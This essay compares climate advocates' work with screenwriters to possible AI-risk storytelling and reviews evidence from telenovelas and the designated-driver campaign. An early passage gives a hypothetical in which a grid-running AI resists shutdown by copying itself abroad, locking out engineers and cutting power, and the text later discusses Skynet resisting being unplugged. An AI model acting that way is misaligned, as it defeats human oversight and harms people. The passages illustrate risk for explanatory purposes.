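# Climate Advocacy's Outreach to Screenwriters as a Model for AI Risk Storytelling

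## What climate advocates ask of screenwriters, and why AI risk advocates are interested

In entertainment outreach, advocates try to influence what writers, producers, novelists and game designers put in their stories. Climate advocates have run an organised effort to do this since about 2019, mostly in Hollywood. They advise on scripts, publish guides for writers, fund fellowships, count how often climate change appears on screen and run experiments on viewers. Some people who want governments and the public to act on the dangers of advanced AI now see this effort as a possible model.

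Climate advocates mostly want ordinary stories (romantic comedies, hospital dramas, police procedurals) set in a world where climate change exists and the characters notice it, rather than more disaster films. Good Energy's *What is a Climate Lens?*, part of a US story consultancy's guide for screenwriters, says climate can appear in any genre, as anything from a passing mention to the main plot of an episode. NRDC's *Lights, Camera, Action on Climate*, from the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, sketches a very small moment in which a couple sit in bed watching television news of wildfires. *Imagine if Hollywood Actually Made Realistic Climate Stories* (Nugent, 2022) cites a subplot in the second season of the drama *Big Little Lies*, in which a girl faints after learning about climate change at school. Good Energy's founder, Anna Jane Joyner, wanted references like these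 in half of all scripts by 2030, at a time when the Norman Lear Center's *Glaring Absence* (2022) put the share containing any climate-related word at 2.8%.

Advocates give several reasons, some better than others, for steering writers away from disaster. One is that fear on its own leaves people helpless. Riches (2026), in *Existential Crisis Comms*, takes this view after talking to representatives of more than twenty organisations, one of whom said they had "a lot to undo" after *The Day After Tomorrow*, the 2004 film in which the climate collapses within days. Nugent recalls that the trailer scared her so badly when she was ten that she has never watched the film. Her anecdote can't settle whether frightening films generally leave viewers helpless, which would take experiments.

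The advocates' claims about writers are more reliable, because they deal with writers every week. Riches's interviewees had learned that screenwriters lose interest once a topic feels like an obligation, and one recommended pitching the story without using the word "climate". The best reason to include climate change, though, is realism. Heat waves, floods and fires are already part of life, so a story set in the present is less accurate if it leaves them out. Advocates can therefore appeal to a writer's interest in accuracy rather than ask for a favour.

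Climate stories on screen have changed since then. Cynthia Littleton, co-editor-in-chief of the trade paper *Variety*, said in Marketplace's *Hollywood is talking (slightly) more about climate change* (2026) that climate films used to be almost all about disaster, and that characters now encounter climate change in their daily lives. The outreach may or may not have caused this change.

Several kinds of organisation do the work:

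- Story consultancies such as Good Energy help film and television writers fit climate into whatever they are already writing.
- Environmental groups lend their experts: NRDC's *Rewrite the Future* programme consults on scripts and runs a fellowship that gives three writers $20,000 each and six months of mentoring.
- University researchers, chiefly at the Norman Lear Center at the University of Southern California (USC), study climate stories and their audiences, and Norman Lear Center's *Climate Change & Storytelling* also lists tip sheets and meetings for writers.
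- Talent agencies, which represent writers and sell their work, provide a route to buyers; the foundation of the agency CAA is a partner in the NRDC fellowship.
- Studio teams work from inside, as at Universal, whose GreenerLight programme, according to NBCUniversal's *Sustainability from Script to Screen* (2023), begins at script development and draws on NRDC's advice.

### What AI catastrophe means

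AI catastrophe here means very large harm caused by advanced AI, either because people lose control of it or because they misuse it. On loss of control, the Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* says that many experts expect AI to become far smarter and more powerful than humans soon, and that there is a good chance we will not be able to control what it does.

Suppose a company gives an AI system the job of running a national electricity grid as cheaply as possible, with authority to buy equipment and write its own software. Engineers notice strange purchases and decide to switch it off. A shutdown would stop the system from meeting its target, so it has already copied itself to rented servers abroad and locked the engineers out. When they try to take the grid back by force, it cuts the power to whole regions for weeks in winter. Water pumps and hospitals fail, and a great many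 people die, even though nobody built the system to hate anyone. In the misuse version, the AI obeys a user who wants to make a virus that kills millions.

AI risk advocacy has mostly relied on experts talking to other experts and to officials. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that some groups have recently adopted strategies more like the climate movement's. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a 2026 post by a communications worker with more than ten years' experience in climate, proposes an AI version of Climate Outreach, a British charity that studies which messages work with which parts of the public and shares the results for free. One commenter warned that the analogy might be "doing too much work". In entertainment, Plausible Studios is a rough counterpart to Good Energy. It is a collective of writers with backgrounds in AI research, policy and journalism,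 and it offers consulting on stories about AI futures.

### The forum case for a realistic AI film

Much of the debate about AI films has taken place on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites popular with people who worry about AI catastrophe. A 2025 LessWrong post, *Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster*, calls for a big film about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly every kind of intellectual work as well as people can. It argues that the public knows the danger only from the *Terminator* films, dismisses it as "silly sci-fi", and will never read an essay on the theory. The film would open in mid-2025 with flawed chatbots and stupid software agents, and its companies and executives would be thinly disguised versions of real ones. It would build very slowly and show the world's destruction only in the last few minutes, so that the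 audience feels how exponential growth works. The post predicts that talk shows, protests, legislation and perhaps an understanding with China would follow.

The post calls for a film in which the world ends, done properly. This is nearly the opposite of what climate advocates ask for, since they have spent two decades moving away from such films.

The complaint about *Terminator* predates the post. In the films, a military AI called Skynet nearly exterminates humanity and sends a robot assassin back in time to finish the job. On a podcast in 2021, the journalist Kelsey Piper said that stories like this, in which robots hate people and hunt them with guns, had done some damage to work on AI risk because they make the idea sound ridiculous. The association is strong. BBC's *AI threats* describes a television presenter who, when a researcher warned of an existential threat, said that the Terminator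 and Skynet came to mind.

skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks the complaint is wrong about the films. Skynet does not hate anyone. It attacks because people try to pull the plug, which is very nearly what the theorists fear: a system with almost any goal has reason to remove whatever could stop it (the jargon is "instrumental convergence"). On skluug's account the case for worry has two steps, that AI may become more powerful than people and that it may not share their goals, and *Terminator* contains both. Denying the resemblance and then describing something that sounds just like it only confuses the listener.

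The plot does seem better than its reputation. But Piper's worry is about what audiences remember, and a viewer can easily forget Skynet's motive and remember only the robot with the gun. Neither of them offers data on that.

*Could realistic depictions of catastrophic AI risks*, from the Effective Altruism Forum, breaks the proposal into three questions: whether a large audience would watch, whether many of them would then take the danger seriously, and whether that would reduce it. The author worries most about attracting an audience, since insisting on realism may make the story duller, and concludes that such a project would very probably not be worth its cost. A commenter added that the success of any single story is mostly luck, though knowing directors and publishers helps.

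The favourite precedent is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that drew more than 100 million American viewers. President Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed", and four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles. One forum post uses the film in its argument, and the film also comes up in the comments on the other. But another commenter pointed to *The Dead Hand*, a history of the arms race, according to which Reagan had been deeply worried about nuclear war since at least his 1980 campaign. If so, the film affected someone who was already largely persuaded. skluug's own precedent has a similar weakness. The philosopher Toby Ord credits the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* with helping to win political support for asteroid preparedness, but by his account a real comet had already struck Jupiter,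 and the news had covered it.

Another objection is that most of the ways AI could end humanity would probably not make an intelligible story. A reply in *Seeking tangible examples of AI catastrophes* makes this point and quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom on "good-story bias", our tendency to overrate scenarios that would work in a film. A realistic film might therefore teach its audience to watch for the wrong thing. Extinction may also be a poor way to rouse people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a test on 3,467 British adults in which extinction was the least mobilising of the AI harms.

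One commenter on the LessWrong post noted that at least two films about misaligned AI were already in production, and another reasonably concluded that Hollywood is the obvious funder of AI blockbusters. That leaves AI risk advocates with the same job as climate advocates, which is to influence films that other people pay for.

### The chain of influence

Advocates' outreach to screenwriters has to influence scripts, those scripts have to reach the screen, and what viewers watch has to change their beliefs before it can lead to new behaviour or policy. Each step needs its own evidence, and good evidence for one step is almost no evidence for the next.

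Measuring the effect of outreach on a script requires estimating how the script would have read without the advice, which counts of workshops or downloads can't show. A writer who contacts a climate consultancy probably had climate in mind already. Comparing drafts from before and after the advice helps. An organisation with more applicants than places could get better evidence by choosing among them at random, then comparing what the accepted and rejected writers produce.

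Tracking a scene from script to screen means checking whether anyone produced the script, whether the scene survived the edit, and how many people watched. Studios abandon many scripts, including good ones.

People who choose to watch a climate film tend to care about the climate already, so comparing them with everyone else doesn't show whether the film changed their views. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people by chance to see the story or something else. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, so a later difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the story. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment of this general kind using short written stories about AI, matched for length and tone so that only the feature under study varied. It concludes that findings from behavioural economics about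 communicating other risks seem to hold for AI too. However, reading a paragraph for a survey is quite different from watching a film at home.

Researchers often report such results as a standardised effect, which is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of answers in the comparison group. If viewers average 56 on a 100-point scale of worry, and the comparison group averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20, the effect is 6/20, or 0.3. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Researchers can use this measure to compare studies that used different scales, but it does not show how long the change lasted or how many people saw the story outside the laboratory.

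The usual explanation for why stories might persuade people is transportation, a viewer's or reader's absorption in a story, which researchers think weakens the urge to argue back. It is better to treat this explanation as a hypothesis, though Riches states it as settled, because someone can be wholly absorbed in a film and leave with the same opinions.

Showing that a change in belief led to a change in behaviour or policy requires records of what people did (letters sent, money given, votes cast) and, for policy, some sign of what influenced policymakers. Scholars disagree about how much public opinion affects policy. *Messages, frames and messengers* cites Gilens and Page, who found that economic elites dominate US policy, and a review by Burstein, who found that public opinion does affect policy, more so when the public is paying attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper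 on AI risk messages, is more hopeful and points to civil rights, climate and gun rights as causes that campaigns pushed onto the political agenda.

Riches asserts that climate stories have changed beliefs, behaviour and voting intentions, and through them what elected officials do. Interviews with the organisations responsible can show what the organisations did, and perhaps which scripts changed, but they cannot establish that the stories had these effects.

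An invented example shows why the early links matter so much. Suppose advocates in a country of 250 million adults advise on 100 scripts. Five gain a serious AI storyline, and two of those reach the screen, with a million adult viewers each and no overlap. A randomised trial finds that the storyline makes an extra 10 in every 100 viewers worried about AI catastrophe, which would be a very good result. The first row of the table shows the outcome in this case, and the other rows change the number of productions, the audience or the strength of the effect.

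| Invented case | Productions on screen | Adult viewers of each | Extra worried viewers per 100 | People changed | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few strong storylines | 2 | 1 million | 10 | 200,000 | 0.08% |
| Many brief mentions | 20 | 1 million | 2 | 400,000 | 0.16% |
| One blockbuster | 1 | 50 million | 10 | 5 million | 2% |

An ordinary opinion poll could not detect the first result. If half of those 200,000 people return to their old view within a month, and one in fifty of the rest writes to a legislator, legislators receive 2,000 letters. Brief mentions do twice as well, even though their effect per viewer is a fifth as large. The climate request rests on this arithmetic, which assumes that a brief mention has some effect. The blockbuster does far better than both, but only because the table assumes 50 million viewers. Most films come nowhere near that number,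 and nobody can guarantee in advance that a film will reach it.

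## Earlier health campaigns in television drama

By the 1970s, long before the climate effort, health campaigners were using moments in popular programmes to try to change what viewers do. Their field, called entertainment-education, puts health or social messages into dramas that people watch for pleasure. Its two most famous successes are a run of Mexican soap operas and the American campaign that made "designated driver" a common phrase. Both probably did some good, but the evidence is weaker than their reputation suggests.

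### Miguel Sabido's telenovelas

The Mexican serials grew out of the unplanned effects of *Simplemente María*, a 1969 Peruvian soap opera about a poor migrant girl who succeeded through her skill with a Singer sewing machine. *Educating Through Television* (Singhal and Rogers, 1989) reports that wherever the show aired in Latin America, sales of Singer machines rose sharply and more young women signed up for sewing classes. Miguel Sabido, a theatre director working at the Mexican network Televisa, wanted to achieve that kind of result on purpose.

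He turned to Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford, for a theory. Bandura held that people learn new behaviour by watching others, whom he called models, and seeing the consequences of what they do. Viewers who see a character gain from an action become readier to copy it. They also have to believe they could do it themselves, a belief Bandura called self-efficacy, so a hero who has always done the right thing is a poor model for viewers full of doubts.

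Sabido built his casts from three types of character. Positive characters live by the value that the serial promotes and prosper, while negative characters reject it and suffer. Transitional characters waver between accepting and rejecting it, and change slowly, with setbacks, over months of episodes. The Communication Initiative's *Sabido Methodology* describes all three types as fundamental and adds that the audience must see the rewards and punishments happen. Sabido also used epilogues, in which a well-known actor spelled out the lesson and told viewers where to go for help.

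*Ven Conmigo* ("Come with Me"), which ran for 280 half-hour episodes in 1975 and 1976, promoted adult literacy. The Mexican government had asked people who could read to teach small groups of people who couldn't, but few learners came forward. In a talk printed in The Psychologist as *Social cognitive theory goes global* (2009), Bandura said a survey had found three reasons: people thought only children could learn to read, that they themselves lacked the ability, and that no educated person would want to spend time on them. In the serial, a popular star played the teacher, her recruits voiced these doubts, and she persuaded them otherwise. The day after one epilogue, 25,000 people turned up to enrol. Singhal and Rogers describe problems on what may be the same occasion. An episode gave the address of a warehouse with free literacy booklets, the staff could not cope, and a huge traffic jam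 followed.

A crowd that appears the day after an announcement is fairly good evidence, since little else could have brought it there. The yearly enrolment figures are much weaker evidence. Bandura gave 90,000 for the year before the serial and about one million for the year it aired, an elevenfold rise. Singhal and Rogers also give about a million, but they call it a 63% increase, which implies more than 600,000 the year before. The Communication Initiative's *Ven Conmigo* repeats the 63% but gives a total of just over 800,000. Sabido, in his own chapter in Frank and Falzone's *Entertainment-Education Behind the Scenes* (2021), gives "more than half a million". Enrolment probably rose, but quoting any one of these figures as the serial's effect means choosing among incompatible accounts.

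The next serial, *Acompáñame* ("Come Along with Me"), promoted family planning through the lives of three sisters. One plans her three children and raises them in harmony. Another, rich and vain, neglects her only son. The third does not believe in contraception and ends up in a shack with more children than her husband's wages can feed. *Television and Fertility* (Basten, 2010) traces the usual figures for the serial's effect to a Mexican report of 1981. Contraceptive sales rose 23% in a year, after rising 7% the year before, and more than 560,000 women enrolled at family planning clinics, an increase of 33% after a fall of 1%. Basten took the figures from the Population Media Center, an organisation that makes serials on Sabido's model. They may still be right, but Mexico had legalised contraception only a few years earlier, so sales might have accelerated anyway. Singhal and Rogers credit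 the serial "along with other factors".

The largest claim concerns Mexico's population growth rate, which Sabido writes fell from 3.7 to 2.4 over five years. In the same book, William Ryerson and Negussie Teffera of the Population Media Center report a nearly identical proportional fall, 34%, but over a decade. But birth rates were also falling in Brazil, where the telenovelas carried no family planning message.

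Brazil provides better evidence than Mexico. Basten describes a study by La Ferrara, Chong and colleagues, who compared parts of the country that the network Globo reached at different times. Women had fewer children where Globo's signal was present, even after the researchers allowed for other differences between areas. Globo's writers filled their stories with small families, though they weren't promoting contraception. In 115 telenovelas, 72% of the leading female characters under 50 had no children and 21% had one. This is encouraging for climate advocates, who also want their subject in the background of ordinary stories. But Brazilians had been watching these families for decades, on a network with very little competition.

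Later serials based on Sabido's model were better tested. In Tanzania, producers broadcast a radio drama in one large region and used the rest of the country for comparison. Bandura reported that more families took up contraception in the broadcast region, and that uptake rose elsewhere once the drama aired there too. *From Watching to Calling* tracked 11,878 calls to the telephone hotline for *Vencer el Miedo*, a 2020 Mexican telenovela about sexual health, to see whether the number and kind of callers changed after key moments in the plot. The results supported Sabido's emphasis on transitional characters, especially ones who resembled the audience.

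Singhal and Rogers were sympathetic to the method, but thought that serials spread knowledge much better than they changed behaviour. They estimated that perhaps only 1 or 2% of the intended audience would act, which is still 100,000 to 200,000 people in an intended audience of ten million.

### The designated driver

Sabido had a whole serial to work with, but Jay Winsten, an assistant dean at the Harvard School of Public Health, asked writers on other people's programmes for a line or two of dialogue.

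Winsten had worked on drink-driving announcements with the Boston television station WBZ. According to The Harvard Crimson's *The Harvard Alcohol Project* (1988), he and others there decided to use "positive peer pressure" and talk about the designated driver rather than just drunk driving. The designated driver, an idea from Scandinavia, is the person a group of friends picks before a night out to stay sober and drive the others home.

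In Hollywood, Winsten's most important ally was Grant Tinker, a former chairman of NBC whom other producers greatly respected. Tinker helped recruit an advisory board, which gave the campaign access to the industry. Harvard staff then spent 25 working weeks meeting 250 writers, producers and executives one at a time, without a public relations agency, asking for support rather than demanding it. In HuffPost's *The Designated Driver Campaign*, Winsten explains that the request was easy to grant because writers were already showing people drinking, and mentioning who was driving required no change to plot or character. Harvard kept reminding people of the campaign with billboards on Sunset Strip, advertisements flown over the beaches at Malibu and table cards for the studios' holiday parties.

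Over four years, more than 160 prime-time programmes, including *Cheers*, *Dallas* and *L.A. Law*, worked the subject into their dialogue, scenes or subplots. The three big networks also ran frequent public service announcements. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Harvard Alcohol Project* cites industry estimates that the campaign received more than $100 million a year in donated airtime. Presidents, police forces and sports leagues endorsed the idea too. This other publicity makes it nearly impossible to say how much the dramas contributed. Advocates who cite the campaign as proof of what a line of dialogue can do tend not to mention the donated airtime.

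The phrase "designated driver" did spread, entering a Random House dictionary in 1991. In a Roper poll that year, 37% of Americans said they had served as a designated driver. In roadside surveys on weekend nights, 5% of drivers called themselves designated drivers in 1986 and 24.7% did in 1996. Over the same period, the share of drivers with any alcohol in their blood fell from 25.9% to 16.9%.

Alcohol-related traffic deaths also fell by 25%, from 23,641 in 1988 to 17,699 in 1992, while other traffic deaths fell by only 5%. If alcohol-related deaths had also fallen by 5%, there would have been about 4,760 more of them in 1992. The comparison helps rule out explanations that apply to all driving, such as safer cars, but it can't separate the campaign's effect from that of the many other measures against drink-driving.

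Mothers Against Drunk Driving, a campaign group founded in 1980, had spent years changing public attitudes and lobbying for tougher laws. States raised the minimum drinking age, mostly between 1984 and 1987, and police enforced the laws more strictly. *Decline In Youth Alcohol-Related Fatalities Attributed To Four Factors* (2001), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, reports that deaths involving alcohol fell 36% between 1982 and 1998. The number of drivers under 21 in fatal crashes with alcohol in their blood fell 61%. This larger drop in the age group covered by the drinking-age laws is a strong reason to credit the laws. Dang (2008), in *Statistical Analysis of Alcohol-Related Driving Trends, 1982-2005*, likewise credits laws with keeping the share of drunk drivers in fatal crashes low after 1997. The National Safety Council's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* names police enforcement and the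 drinking age among the causes of the long decline.

The timing is the best argument for Winsten's campaign. Most of the drinking-age laws were in place by 1987, yet progress had stalled in the mid-1980s, and deaths fell sharply only after the campaign began. But after 1992 deaths stayed at around 17,000 a year for several years, even though designated drivers were becoming more common. Harvard's explanation is that social drinkers had changed their habits and problem drinkers had not. This is plausible, and it implies that the campaign didn't reach the people most likely to kill someone.

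It is not certain that designated drivers reduce drunk driving. NHTSA notes that the driver may still drink, only less than the passengers, and that the passengers may drink more because they have a lift home. In the 1996 roadside survey, about a third of designated drivers had been drinking, roughly twice the rate among all drivers. However, designated drivers are usually on their way home from places where people drink, and 95% of them were under the legal limit. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) summarised a 2005 research review by Ditter, Elder and colleagues under the title *Effectiveness of Designated Driver Promotion Programs to Reduce Alcohol-Impaired Driving is Unknown*. The reviewers found only one study of a population-wide campaign. In that study, more people said that they always chose a designated driver, but there was no significant change in how many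 admitted to driving after drinking.

The campaign very probably taught Americans a phrase and a habit, and it may have saved many lives. But according to a case study that Harvard itself reprints, nobody can definitively determine the campaign's effect without a comparison group of people who missed it.

### How Hollywood, Health & Society works

Winsten's success drew other advocacy groups to Hollywood. By the late 1990s, according to Folb and Rosenthal, who have led the outreach and the research at Hollywood, Health & Society, scores of groups were lobbying writers about guns, smoking, addiction and other issues. Some writers found the pressure overwhelming. They wanted facts from someone without an agenda, so they began calling the CDC. The agency set up a small unit to answer them in 1998, but two years later it had more questions than it could handle and looked for an outside partner.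 The Norman Lear Center won the contract, which led to Hollywood, Health & Society.

The service is free to writers. A writer calls or emails with a question, and staff find a doctor, scientist or other expert who can answer it, often at short notice. Kate Folb, the director, described the programme to NPR (2014) as a "one-stop shop". In 2015, writers on the medical series *Royal Pains* asked for help with a story about a transgender teenager who has complications from her treatment. The programme put them in touch with John Turco, a specialist in hormone therapy. The writers then decided to make the story as much about the doctor's compassion for his patient as about the medicine. The programme had no say in that decision, because its experts only advise.

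The programme blurs the line between answering writers' questions and promoting subjects. An earlier director, Sandra de Castro Buffington, told Grist that it doesn't even pitch storylines, but grants pay for work on particular topics, such as the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law. From 2011 the programme also held gatherings at Norman Lear's home, where senior people in the industry met climate scientists and campaigners, with the stated purpose of inspiring stories about climate change. Writers are free to ignore all of this, but other people choose which subjects the programme presents to them.

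For many years the programme has honoured accurate and useful storylines after broadcast at an annual ceremony, long known as the Sentinel Awards. Writers get little public recognition in Hollywood, so a prize is an inexpensive incentive, and it gives the programme a reason to publicise the episode again.

Under the heading "Impact by the numbers", a leaflet from Hollywood, Health & Society lists 4,800 inquiries, 2,600 aired storylines, and 1,100 series and pilots. These totals are impressive, but like counts of workshops or downloads, they measure activity rather than effect. The storyline figure does at least show that the stories aired, but it includes both storylines that an expert transformed and those in which the expert corrected the name of a drug, and counts them equally.

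The Lear Center surveys viewers to study the effects of storylines. After the *Royal Pains* episode, its researchers compared regular viewers who had seen the 11-minute storyline with regular viewers who had missed it. Those who had seen it were more supportive of transgender people and of related policies. The comparison is better than most because the network had not advertised the storyline, so people had little reason to watch or avoid the episode because of it. But the researchers had no time to survey viewers beforehand, and they did not randomly assign who watched. Folb and Rosenthal say they often give up tight experimental control in order to study real audiences in ordinary conditions. That is a reasonable choice for a programme that has to work to broadcasters' schedules, though it provides weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial would.

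### One small act

The literacy and designated-driver campaigns each promoted one specific act that required little of the viewer, that hardly anyone objected to, and that a character could perform on screen. An adult could join a reading class, or a man in a bar could order a soda because it was his turn to drive. The sewing machine in *Simplemente María* also fits this pattern, though nobody planned its effect on viewers. Bandura's theory would predict the pattern, since viewers can copy only what a character visibly does and are more likely to try something that looks manageable.

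The lack of opposition mattered as much as the simplicity. Sabido writes that adult literacy was his easiest subject because no one was against it. Winsten faced no industry opposition either. Brewers and distillers backed his campaign because drunk driving was bad for their image. *Acompáñame* fits this pattern less well, because contraception was controversial in a Catholic country. Sabido calls family planning his hardest subject, and Singhal and Rogers attribute the serial's success to cooperation among the government, family planning organisations, Televisa and the Catholic Church. A foreign advocate or a small charity could not easily arrange such cooperation in Hollywood.

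Viewers also needed places where they could act on what they had seen. Mexico had reading groups and clinics, although the booklets ran short. When a Peruvian channel repeated *Acompáñame* in 1979, it left in the addresses and telephone numbers of clinics in Mexico City, which puzzled viewers in Peru.

Some caution is in order because people retell the campaigns that worked, and others may have asked for something just as small and failed unnoticed. Winsten also listed his reasons for success only after his campaign had succeeded. Even so, the first big environmental effort after his fits the same pattern. Studio and network heads who admired his campaign set up the Environmental Media Association, which had popular characters recycle and nag their friends to do the same. According to Harvard, recycling caught on because it was as clearly defined and easy to show as choosing a designated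 driver.

Climate change has been harder to get on air. In 2014 Hollywood, Health & Society encouraged an episode of the Disney children's cartoon *Doc McStuffins* in which a wise owl remarks that big storms get bigger as the earth gets warmer. The line was as short as anything Winsten had asked for, but it didn't suggest anything viewers could do. The network contested it before letting it through, and Folb and Rosenthal suspect that networks in those years were afraid of dividing their audiences and upsetting advertisers.

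## Good Energy's playbook and script consulting

Folb and Rosenthal suspected that networks feared dividing their audiences, and Anna Jane Joyner heard something similar from the industry a few years later. Joyner had spent her whole career on climate campaigns, and around the end of 2018 she began calling screenwriters to ask why climate change was missing from their scripts. According to Good Energy's *Story of Us*, writers, directors, producers and executives told her they were eager to tackle the subject but afraid of alienating or boring people. She launched Good Energy, a small nonprofit, in July 2019 to help them. Its main products are a free online playbook and a consulting service.

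### How it started

Joyner's father, an evangelical megachurch pastor, denied that climate change was real, and she once spent a year trying to change his mind for a television documentary series. In *How climate change is portrayed in popular culture*, she told the journalist David Roberts that her father had moved "to some degree". He was moved by a scientist who had set out to debunk climate science and ended up confirming it, not by the evangelical climate leaders she introduced him to. Joyner thinks it helped that the scientist was older, white and politically moderate. She now argues that stories succeed where data fail, although the person who influenced her father most was a scientist with data.

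Good Energy grew out of an episode of *Madam Secretary*, a CBS political drama. In 2018, Alex Maggio, a writer on the show, was planning a story about a young woman who challenges her powerful evangelical father over climate change. While researching the story, he contacted a former intern of Joyner's, who told him that such a person existed. Joyner helped shape the character, then asked Maggio to introduce her to every screenwriter he knew.

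The first money came from the Sierra Club, an environmental group Joyner had often worked with. In an interview with the screenwriter John August (2022) for *Scriptnotes, Episode 547*, she said it paid for a pilot in which she talked to many writers and held two events. Michael Bloomberg's foundation, Bloomberg Philanthropies, came next and wanted proof that she could measure the results. She could point to groups already doing similar work on other subjects, such as Define American, which advises writers on immigration storylines. When the playbook launched, Bloomberg Philanthropies' *Good Energy Launches Groundbreaking Resource to Help Hollywood Accurately Portray Climate Crisis* listed six more backers, including the Walton Family Foundation and the foundation of the talent agency CAA. Walton's money paid for a website instead of the PDF Joyner had first planned.

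### What the playbook tells writers

The playbook came out in April 2022. Joyner wrote it with two television writers, Carmiel Banasky and Rae Binstock. More than 100 film and television writers gave feedback. Joyner told Elber of the Associated Press that one big obstacle was that writers heard "climate story" and thought of the apocalypse. Quinn Emmett, a screenwriter who advised on the project, kept asking whether a screenwriter could easily get something practical out of each section.

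The playbook defines a climate story very broadly to steer writers away from apocalyptic stories. Good Energy's *Climate for Every Story* sets out four levels.

| Level | What appears on screen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Placement | Climate-friendly objects or habits that nobody need mention | Characters in *A Quiet Place* use solar panels, which make no noise that would attract the aliens |
| Mention | A passing remark | A woman in *Dead to Me* faints on seeing a man she thought she had murdered, and blames climate anxiety |
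| World | Climate events that affect the characters without driving the plot | Storms and the end of bananas in *Years and Years* |
| Character | A plot and characters driven by climate change | A middle-aged woman in *Woman at War* sabotages fossil fuel infrastructure |

The bottom of this scale is easy for writers to reach, but it may have very little effect on viewers. Joyner also counts the flood in the Korean film *Parasite* as placement, while granting that many people would not connect it with climate change. The solar panels in *A Quiet Place* might make solar panels seem normal, but viewers would hardly learn from them that the climate is a problem. Joyner told August "we know that that works" because it worked with smoking. In the same conversation, Emmett pointed out that beating smoking had also taken warning labels, lawsuits and restaurant bans. The designated-driver campaign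 raises the same difficulty.

Much of the playbook concerns character. Its chapters include "Every Character Is a Climate Character" and "Processing Climate Emotions", which rest on the idea that a person's worry, guilt or denial about the climate is useful material for a writer. Britt Wray, a climate psychology expert who advises the group, holds that grief and anxiety are not inherently bad and hope is not inherently good. Joyner agrees. She lives on the Gulf Coast of Alabama, where she expects hurricanes to destroy much of what she knows whatever anyone does about emissions, and she gets annoyed when funders want every story to offer hope and solutions. One of her favourite climate films is *First Reformed*, which she calls dark. Good Energy is therefore less opposed to frightening stories than climate advocates in general seem to be, and objects instead that apocalypse was nearly the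 only climate story being told.

The first published version of the playbook, Good Energy (2022), also had a section called "The villain's backstory". Joyner's own villain is the fossil fuel industry. She objects even to the phrase "humans cause climate change", because she thinks a small group of powerful people made the decisions that mattered. She also argues that the oil company BP popularised the term "carbon footprint" to shift the blame onto individuals.

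This bears on the advice she emphasises most, which is to avoid shame. The playbook's cheat sheet has 16 ideas, according to the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Good Energy Releases Playbook for How Hollywood Can Better Portray Climate*, and one of them is that no character should shame another for flying or using a plastic straw. Roberts gave the best argument for this rule. He remembers Green Week, around 2007, when NBC put green content into all its programmes. In almost every show he watched, a character became obsessed with tiny lifestyle changes, nagged everyone else and got over it by the end of the episode. The writers knew nothing about the subject, so they used the only association they had with it.

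Green Week's nagging characters were much like the recycling enthusiasts the Environmental Media Association had promoted in a campaign that Harvard counted as a success. Good Energy wants writers to avoid such pestering, and Joyner thinks a story that shames people may be worse than no climate story at all. Harvard and Good Energy could both be right, because nagging may spread a small habit like recycling while making people dislike the cause, which Good Energy cares about much more than the habit.

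In interviews for the playbook, the team also found that some writers felt too guilty about their own carbon footprints to write honestly about the climate. The playbook addresses this guilt with a chapter called "Hypocrites Unite!" and a line from the campaigner Bill McKibben, who calls hypocrisy the price of admission.

The cheat sheet also advises writers to treat climate change as something happening now, and to let people from the places it hits hardest, often Black and Indigenous communities, lead their own stories without waiting for a white saviour. Dorothy Fortenberry, a writer on *The Handmaid's Tale*, told Elber that Hollywood tends not to write about the people climate change is affecting, such as farmers in Bangladesh, Peru and Kentucky. She thinks the subject would come up naturally if it did.

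Good Energy's advice on showing climate solutions is mostly about props. The organization suggests putting solar panels on any roof in the script and giving the kitchen an electric stove, the driver an electric car and the office worker a refillable water bottle.

According to Good Energy's *What You'll Get Out of This Playbook*, writers are legally free to use the playbook's "story seeds", short fictional starting points. "Maria's Two Worlds", by a NASA scientist and a consultant on Marvel's fictional universe, follows one girl through two versions of the next half-century. The playbook also includes invented episodes of real shows that have ended. In one, written for Good Energy by a *BoJack Horseman* writer, BoJack goes to his school reunion and finds that all the monarch butterflies from his drama club have died. The joke suits the show's bleak humour far better than a speech about climate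 change would.

### Adding climate to one scene

In an invented family drama, Ruth wants to sell her late mother's house on the Florida coast, and her brother Paul wants to keep it for his children. While they are clearing out the kitchen, Paul finds an estate agent's card in a drawer and realises that Ruth has already had the house valued. He walks out. The scene exists to show that she went behind his back, and nothing in it concerns the climate.

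The method begins with questions. In TheWrap's *Why Screenwriters Should Keep Climate Change Top of Mind in Their Scripts*, Joyner suggests asking what climate change is doing where the story is set, what it will do there in ten years, and whether the characters would worry about it or discuss it. In this example, the answers are rising water and worse storms. Ruth has thought about both, and Paul has deliberately avoided doing so. The writer can then work up the scale.

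1. Change the set. Storm shutters lean against the wall, and an old water stain runs round the kitchen at ankle height. Neither character remarks on them, so this is placement.
2. Change one line. Paul says he wants his children to grow old in this house. In the first draft Ruth replies that they live in Ohio. Now she replies that, the way the sea is rising, they will need a boat to get to the fridge. The new line still argues for selling and is still a joke at Paul's expense, but it is also a climate mention.
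3. Take out any shaming. A clumsier draft has Ruth scold Paul for driving down in a pickup truck. That makes her the nag, and viewers will side with him.
4. Decide whether to go further. If the drawer also holds a letter in which the insurer refuses to renew the policy, climate change has given Ruth a reason to sell. The scene has moved up to the "world" level, and the plot has begun to depend on the climate.

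The request is easy to grant because a writer who stops after the third step has changed only some props and one line, and Paul still finds the card and walks out. However, the scene is set in a house by the sea, where climate is a natural subject. If Ruth and Paul were quarrelling in a lawyer's office in Ohio, a line about sea level would sound like an advertisement, and the honest answer to Joyner's questions might be that the climate does not come up.

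### The consulting service

Writers who want more than the playbook can hire Good Energy. According to Good Energy's *Explore Climate in Any Story*, the client books a free 15-minute call, and the staff then send a description of the work and a price. The first visit to a writers' room is also free. Clients can buy several things:

- research briefs on a single topic, which look for the drama in it
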